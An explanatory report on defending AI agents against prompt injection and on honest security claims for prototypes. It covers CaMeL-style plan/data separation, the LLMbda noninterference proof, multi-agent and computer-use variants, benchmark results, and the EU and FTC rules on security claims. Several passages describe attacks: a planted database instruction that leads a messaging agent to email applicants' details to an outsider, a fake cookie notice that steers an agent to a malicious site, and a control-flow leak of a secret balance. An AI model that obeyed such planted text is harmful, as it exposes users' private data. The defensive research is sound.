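The abstract claims that the system reduces enforcement latency, the delay between deciding on a rule and enforcing it, but this claim has much less support. Nobody has measured the delay. The paper's figure of under a millisecond is a design target, and Sharma leaves measurement to future work. The model check could not have measured the delay because none of the model's five variables represents elapsed time.

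### Limiting prompt injection by construction

A developer can also arrange an agent so that a successful injection can do little. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program, without seeing any outside material. A quarantined model extracts information from the outside material but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a policy before making it.

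*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but it cannot make the agent take an action outside the plan. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot defeat it by repeatedly rewording an injection.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but the support agent gets its requests from strangers. The agent's developer would have to give the privileged model a fixed instruction, such as "answer the next ticket", and treat the ticket as untrusted data. The plan might then be to fetch the logged-in customer's record, have the quarantined model draft a reply, and send that reply to the address on the account. A malicious ticket could corrupt the reply's text, but it couldn't add a second lookup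 or change the recipient.

The guarantee is also weak if the plan allows too much. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policies on a task to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every available tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tool to use.

Even a sensible plan can contain a branch that an attacker can exploit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents' plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent, still following its plan, clicks on it and ends up on a malicious website.

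### Tracking data without leaks

CaMeL's policies can stop some of these attacks, for example by blocking payments to anyone whose account details came from an untrusted source. However, the policies work only if the interpreter tracks the data correctly. The plans are written in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of the language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

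Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this kind. Suppose a customer's balance is secret and a malicious plan contains these steps:

1. Set `rich` and `tmp` to true.
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, email the attacker.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes `tmp`, and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. Step 3 then does nothing. The interpreter marks a variable only when assigning to it, so `rich` still counts as public and the email goes out. If the balance is low, step 3 sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The attacker can therefore tell whether the balance is high, although the interpreter never let a value marked as secret reach the email tool.

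Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, changing a secret input cannot change the probability of anything a public observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The same theorem limits the influence of untrusted inputs on trusted results. It covers every program in the language, including code a model writes while the agent is running. It also applies to the interpreter that runs the agent, so there is no separate formal model that could stop matching the code.

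The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the language model's responses are fixed and depend only on the current conversation. A service that carried information from one conversation to another would break this assumption. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model, and it relies on the developer to label the data correctly. Programs can also choose to treat an untrusted value as trusted, which is called "endorsing" it. Without this, the agent could not pay a bill from a file, because everything in the file is untrusted.

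The researchers then tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks from AgentDojo. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking where the text came from couldn't help, because a genuine request would have come from the same file.

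The low attack success rate partly reflects cases that were easy to defend against. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would not normally call. Separating the planner from outside text is usually enough to defeat those attacks, even if the system doesn't track data. A developer who reports a success rate for such a design should also give the rate for the harder cases.

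*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before a CaMeL plan runs. Software turns the plan into a formal model, and a model checker tests it against rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might require somebody's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks it, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

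The software generates a new formal model from each plan, which avoids the drift that OpenClaw's developers warn about. The translation could still contain errors. The check assumes that loops can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the size of a payment, can be checked only when the plan runs.

### Several protected agents

A guarantee about each agent doesn't automatically extend to the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

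The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, and its privileged model added the email to its plan. Each agent's individual guarantees held, but the applicants' details still went to the attacker.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks outside data from entering an instruction. They compared it with the alternatives on five language models, using the fixed attacks from AgentDojo. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

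The design is a better reason for confidence than the zero successful attacks, since GPT-5.5, one of the five models, also resisted every attack without any protection. However, the implementation extends CaMeL's interpreter and can miss the same hidden dependencies. The argument for the design is sound only if the interpreter tracks data correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

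### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that has to plan everything in advance cannot respond well to surprises. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. Most failures happened because an agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it had seen some data.

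The loss of performance was greater for agents that operate a computer. The system built by Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The privileged model's plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, because they had to cover many possible screens.

Neither of these experiments used policies on data, which can add to the cost. Garby and colleagues measured this on 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each and no attacks:

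| Agent | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| LLMbda agent | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

The comparison favours LLMbda somewhat, because its agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, the LLMbda agent's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. With only 16 tasks, the differences between the first and third rows could also be due to chance.

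How much a fixed plan would limit the support agent depends on its tickets. Questions about a bill would probably fit a fixed plan, but diagnosing an unfamiliar fault often means choosing each command based on the result of the last one. The developer could use a fixed plan for the routine tickets and pass the rest to a person.

### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world, not only about its software. The approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

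A modest version for the support agent would model the database, the login system and the email server, and specify that no reply contains another customer's record. A more ambitious version would also cover cases where the agent persuades an employee to look up the record and send it, so its world model would have to describe how employees react to persuasive messages.

Critics doubt that anyone can build world models of this second kind. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, not the world. Strong guarantees about physical or social effects would need far more detailed models, and far more data about current conditions, than anyone has. The file guard that checked only the text of a path had the same problem on a small scale.

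The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose hold only relative to the world model, which can include uncertainty and make cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. Developers could also begin with limited uses for which engineers already have good models. This approach is reasonable for a database or an industrial controller, but less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant's effects include whatever people do after reading its answers, and a sufficiently cautious model might rule out most of those answers.

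Stating the guarantee as a probability doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model omits something important. If harm could be certain in that case, the overall limit is:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

The real limit is therefore about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly change it. Only more confidence in the world model would change it much, and that confidence has to come from observation and testing.

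The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Since 2024 the clearest progress has been in verification. Proving properties of software takes much less work with language models, and LLMbda provides a guarantee about probabilities for agents that contain a language model. Both kinds of proof deal with programs and data, so neither requires predicting how an employee will react to an email.

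## Why a prototype should not be presented as tested, hardened and proved

A developer can harden an AI system, have people attack it and prove things about some of its parts long before it is ready for real use. But if the developer then says "our prototype has completed penetration testing, production hardening and formal verification", readers can form a false belief about the system they are going to use, even if every part of that sentence has some basis in fact.

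### The argument

The case against such a sentence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that a system has completed this work is to assert that somebody did the work on that system and that the results still hold for it.
2. Each result holds for one version and configuration, and against one threat model.
3. A prototype's developer has not yet settled its version, configuration or threat model.
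4. The statement is therefore either false, or true of something other than the system people will use.

Developers publish "completed a penetration test" as a reason to trust the system, and readers take it that way. This answers a developer who might object to the first premise by saying that the phrase only reports an event, so even a test that uncovers ten serious flaws is complete once the testers send their report. The objection is weaker for "hardened" and "verified" because they describe the system's present state. "Completed" suits hardening least, since patching and replacing credentials never end.

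Security evidence about one version of a system may not apply to another. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and its successor resisted the same attacker so differently that a test of one would have been a poor guide to the other. Bhargavan warns that verified code may lose its guarantees when somebody modifies it. The evidence also depends on the threat model. If the testers had access only to the ticket form, their clean report is not evidence that the system would withstand a dishonest employee with a database password.

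The third premise is true of most prototypes, but the conclusion also requires that the version people use differ from the tested one in a way that affects security. Many changes don't affect security. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction for products already on sale, because a manufacturer may have to repeat its security assessment after a "substantial modification". Under recital 39, a new feature that increases the risk, such as a new input field, usually counts as substantial, while adding languages to the menus generally doesn't. By this standard, giving the support agent a tool that issues refunds would be a substantial change, but translating its ticket form into French would not.

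The same recital exempts security updates that are meant to reduce risk and don't change the product's purpose. That exemption is sensible for deciding when a manufacturer must repeat a legal assessment, but it is a poor guide to whether a test result still holds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes an example in its complaint *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.* The company was behind Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In June 2022, Nomad changed its code in response to a security audit. According to the complaint, the new code interacted with an existing entry in one of the service's programs, and the program stopped properly checking whether messages were genuine. This let anyone withdraw other people's money, and the service lost about $186 million within hours of the first theft in August. A report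 on the code before the change could not have covered this flaw.

To apply an old result to a new version, a developer therefore has to show that nothing relevant has changed. Few developers will be able to do this because prototypes change so often.

### Four cases

A misleading claim of completion can arise in four ways, which need different corrections:

| What happened | Example | Accurate wording |
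|---|---|---|
| Nobody did the work | The developer ran an automated scan and called it a penetration test | "Nobody has carried out a penetration test" |
| Somebody plans to do it | The developer has booked two testers for March | "Two testers will attack version 0.6 in March" |
| Somebody did it on one part | The developer proved a property of the lookup tool | "We have proved one property of the lookup tool" |
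| Somebody did it on an earlier version | Testers attacked version 0.3, but users will get version 0.5 | "Testers attacked version 0.3, and nobody has tested version 0.5" |

Developers who claim work that nobody did may not intend to deceive. For instance, the status page of the cryptographic library libcrux listed files as verified although the build system had skipped their proofs.

Planned security work is not evidence about the system's security. Booking a penetration test suggests that the developer takes security seriously, but the testers might find nothing or might quickly take control of the agent. Developers sometimes write that a system is "undergoing" a test, which could mean that testing has started or only that someone has requested a quote.

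Work on only one part of a prototype is harder to judge, because the part may be important and the work excellent. Kobeissi uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they actually verified. A reader can find such a gap by asking whether the security claim also depends on parts that the work didn't cover. For example, the claim that a stranger cannot obtain another customer's record depends on the login code, the agent's memory and the container as well as the lookup tool.

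A little arithmetic shows how quickly a result for an earlier version loses its value. Suppose a reader thought there was an even chance that version 0.3 had a serious flaw, and a clean report lowered this to 0.33. The developer then makes eight changes, each with a 10 per cent chance of adding a serious flaw. If the changes are independent and none removes an old flaw, the chance that the current version has at least one serious flaw is:

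1 − 0.67 × 0.9^8 ≈ 0.71

After only three changes, the reader's estimate is back above 0.5. The old report still has some value, because without it the estimate after eight changes would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^8, or about 0.78, instead of 0.71. But readers can reach 0.71 only if they know which version the testers attacked and roughly how much has changed since. A developer who publishes the report without its version number encourages them to keep using the estimate of 0.33.

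The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and some changes will remove flaws. If those eight changes are repairs, the system might be safer than the one the testers saw, but the developer would need a new test to show it.

### Objections

Nobody should assume that a prototype is untested. Some prototypes get better testing than most products, as OpenAI's unreleased safeguards did from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI could truthfully report what the institute found in each round of testing, provided that it didn't present an early round's results as results for the final safeguards.

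Proofs of unchanged components are a better counterexample. If the lookup tool's code is the same in version 0.5 as in version 0.4, the theorem about it is still true and need not be proved again. The developer only has to confirm that the code is identical and that the proof's assumptions still hold. A new login system, for example, might break an assumption by supplying the wrong customer number.

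Even if both conditions hold, the theorem may support the security claim less than before. Suppose the new refund tool reads customer records directly from the database. Everything the developer proved about the lookup tool remains true, but the agent can now also reach the records through the refund tool, and nobody has proved anything about that route.

Penetration test results are harder to carry over from one system to another, because attackers combine weaknesses in different parts of a system, as the US government's testers did with ChatGPT Agent. A component that withstood a test in one system may therefore fail in another, even if its code is unchanged.

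A developer could also freeze the prototype at version 0.5, including its language model, tools and container, then hire testers, check every control and prove the lookup tool correct. A frozen prototype is still a prototype, so the third premise is false in this case, and the developer may say that all three kinds of work have been done on version 0.5.

Freezing an agent is difficult in practice, though. If another company hosts the language model, that company may update or withdraw it. Most developers also freeze a prototype only for a demonstration or a paper, then resume changing it. Even when all three results are sound, they don't prove that the agent is secure. An attacker could still plant a note in the agent's memory if the test excluded the memory, the controls didn't limit it, and the proof covered only the lookup tool.

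Experienced engineers probably already discount anything labelled "prototype", but readers can't tell from the label how much to discount it or which parts to worry about. Putting "formally verified" in the same sentence encourages them to discount it less. Libcrux's pre-release version numbers, for instance, didn't stop people from relying on it.

There is also some evidence that less expert readers rely on security claims. The FTC cites an outside analysis that found Nomad's users deposited more money per person than a competitor's users did. According to the analysis, this suggested "deep trust in Nomad's security among bridge users". This evidence is indirect, since people may have had other reasons to deposit more. Nomad also didn't advertise its service as a prototype, so the analysis can't show how much that label would have put people off.

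A developer who admits to security gaps may lose sales to a rival who has more gaps but mentions none. The analysis of Nomad also suggested that its "security appeals are marketable", which gives a company good reason to keep making them. Bhargavan describes learning to resist the temptation to oversimplify a library's guarantees to reach a larger audience.

Buyers can reduce this penalty by asking every supplier who did the work, on which version, when, and what they left out. A supplier who won't answer then looks worse than one who admits to gaps. Candour helped Amazon's verified library, which came out better than libcrux in Kobeissi's comparison partly because Amazon had been clearer about what its proofs covered. But it helped only because somebody audited both libraries. Candid developers are still at a disadvantage where nobody checks, and this objection has no complete answer.

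It is better to report each result with its version, date and scope than to publish nothing until the design is settled. Waiting would avoid false impressions, but it would also deprive readers of useful evidence. A finding in one prototype can warn other developers who use the same tools, and an old clean report still has a little value after several changes to the prototype. The developer can disclose that an unrepaired flaw exists without giving the steps for exploiting it.

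### What EU law adds

Under Article 4 of the Cyber Resilience Act, EU member states may not block a developer who meets its conditions from showing or releasing some unfinished software that does not comply with the Act. One condition is a visible sign disclosing the non-compliance. For a prototype at a trade fair or demonstration, the sign must also make clear that the product won't go on the market until it complies.

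For unfinished software, the sign must also state that the software will be available only for testing. The permission for test releases doesn't cover safety components as defined in other EU product laws.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* list alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software. They also quote recital 37, which says that, besides displaying a sign, the developer should assess the risks before release and meet the Act's security requirements as far as possible, and should not force users to upgrade to a version meant only for testing.

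These provisions will matter more from 11 December 2027, when the Act's main obligations begin to apply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, which announced non-binding guidance in July 2026, gives that date. Some reporting duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

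The support agent might not fall under the Act. The Act covers products supplied commercially, and the *FAQs on the CRA* explain that a product made for one's own use isn't placed on the market. The Act probably wouldn't apply to a company that built the agent only for its own help desk, but it probably would if the company sold the agent to other companies as software to install.

A sign saying that software doesn't comply is useful but crude. Readers can't tell from it whether anybody has attacked the software, and even compliant software can have flaws. A developer could also display the sign next to the words "penetration-tested, hardened and formally verified". Both might be accurate, but many readers would give more weight to the impressive words. Developers should therefore put a proper account of the evidence beside the sign.

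### Two cases in the United States

The FTC can act against companies for deceptive claims and unfair practices, including in security. Two recent cases show what it expects, although both involve products with real users rather than prototypes.

Nomad called itself "security-first", and one of its social media posts quoted its chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". The FTC alleges that Nomad's engineers mostly tested whether the service accepted valid messages and did not test whether it rejected certain invalid ones. Testers of the support agent would make the equivalent mistake if they checked that customers could see their own records but never tried to fetch another customer's.

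Nomad also knew that it needed somebody experienced in hardening this kind of software, but it opened the service before hardening it. It had no quick way to halt withdrawals, although it had said in its marketing that letting $100 million leave in one transaction without a cut-out was absurd. When the thefts began, the company relied on an engineer who was on a plane and sent pieces of code through a chat. The money was gone by the time the company shut the service down. The FTC puts users' losses at more than $100 million, even after the company recovered some of the assets.

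The FTC's complaint accuses Nomad of misrepresentation for implying that it followed secure development practices when it hadn't. This accusation is about the work Nomad claimed to have done, and is separate from any claim that the service was safe. "We have completed production hardening" is also a claim about work. On the FTC's reasoning, a company that said this without having done the hardening could face the same accusation.

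Nomad's managers privately described the service in terms that would have suited a prototype, and users would have benefited from reading the same description on the website. After a bug cost one user money, the chief executive internally called the service a free interface to software that might have bugs. The chief operating officer agreed not to repay the user because "there are no guarantees of safety".

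The company neither admitted nor denied these allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025). The proposed settlement would forbid the company to misrepresent its security practices and require an independent assessment of its security programme every two years. The FTC (2025) invited public comments on the proposal until 20 January 2026.

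The other case concerned Illuminate Education, an educational technology company that had suffered a data breach. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *When 'We Take Security Seriously' Isn't Enough* reports that the FTC gave final approval to a ten-year order on 5 June 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders*, which describes the proposed version of the order, the company must obtain periodic outside assessments of its security, and its chief information security officer must certify compliance every year. Illuminate therefore has to keep producing dated evidence and can no longer rely on general assurances.

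Neither case settles what a developer may say about a prototype that only a few testers can use. But the FTC's reasoning in the Nomad case concerned what the company had told its users and what it had done, so a developer who gave a prototype to paying customers and called it hardened would have little reason to expect the word "prototype" to be a defence.

### A worked statement for the support agent

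Suppose the support agent's developer is about to offer version 0.5 to its first outside customer. The website has this sentence:

> Our support agent has completed penetration testing, production hardening and formal verification.

The developer's records tell a more complicated story. A hired firm attacked version 0.3 in March, before the agent had a new language model and a refund tool. The developer's own staff have checked some of the controls in version 0.5. The proof covers only the lookup tool. An accurate statement might read:

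> This is the security status of the support agent, version 0.5 (a prototype), on 5 October 2026. Nobody has penetration-tested version 0.5, which has a new language model and can issue refunds. From 2 to 13 March 2026, two testers from [name of firm] attacked version 0.3 through the ticket form. They sent 1,200 hostile tickets, adapting them as they went, and did not obtain another customer's record. We excluded the agent's memory and attacks by our own staff from that test. The same firm will test version 0.5 in November. On 28 September, our own engineers tested three production hardening controls in version 0.5. The container could not reach an unapproved server, a search of it found no database password, and the form rejected a customer's 21st ticket of the day. These checks excluded the agent's memory and the refund tool's privileges. We have not yet restored a backup, tuned the alerts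 or asked anybody outside the company to repeat the checks. For formal verification, our engineers proved that the lookup tool returns only records with the logged-in customer's account number, and the proof checker accepted the proof for version 0.5 on the same day. The proof excludes the language model, the login code, the database, the compiler and the refund tool, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the specification.

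The testers attacked an earlier version, the proof covers only one part of the system, the next test is only planned, and nobody has restored a backup. The short sentence on the website made all four look like finished work on the current system.

The longer version also lets a customer estimate, from the 1,200 failed tickets, that each attack ticket has at most about a 0.25 per cent chance of succeeding, but only against version 0.3 and only if it resembles the testers' tickets. The refund tool is the obvious gap, since nobody outside the company has attacked it and the proof doesn't cover it. A sensible customer might try the agent with invented records now and wait for November's results before connecting real ones, or ask the developer to switch off refunds.

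Some developers already publish the limits of their evidence. OpenClaw, for instance, states that its formal models don't prove the assistant secure in all respects. A statement like the support agent's takes more work to maintain than a slogan, because every release can make part of it out of date. The developer can automate some of this work by recording the version with each result and having the build system flag results from older versions.

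When there is room for only one sentence, such as on a slide, the developer can still be accurate: "In prototype 0.5, our staff have tested three controls and proved one property of the lookup tool, and the last outside test was of version 0.3."
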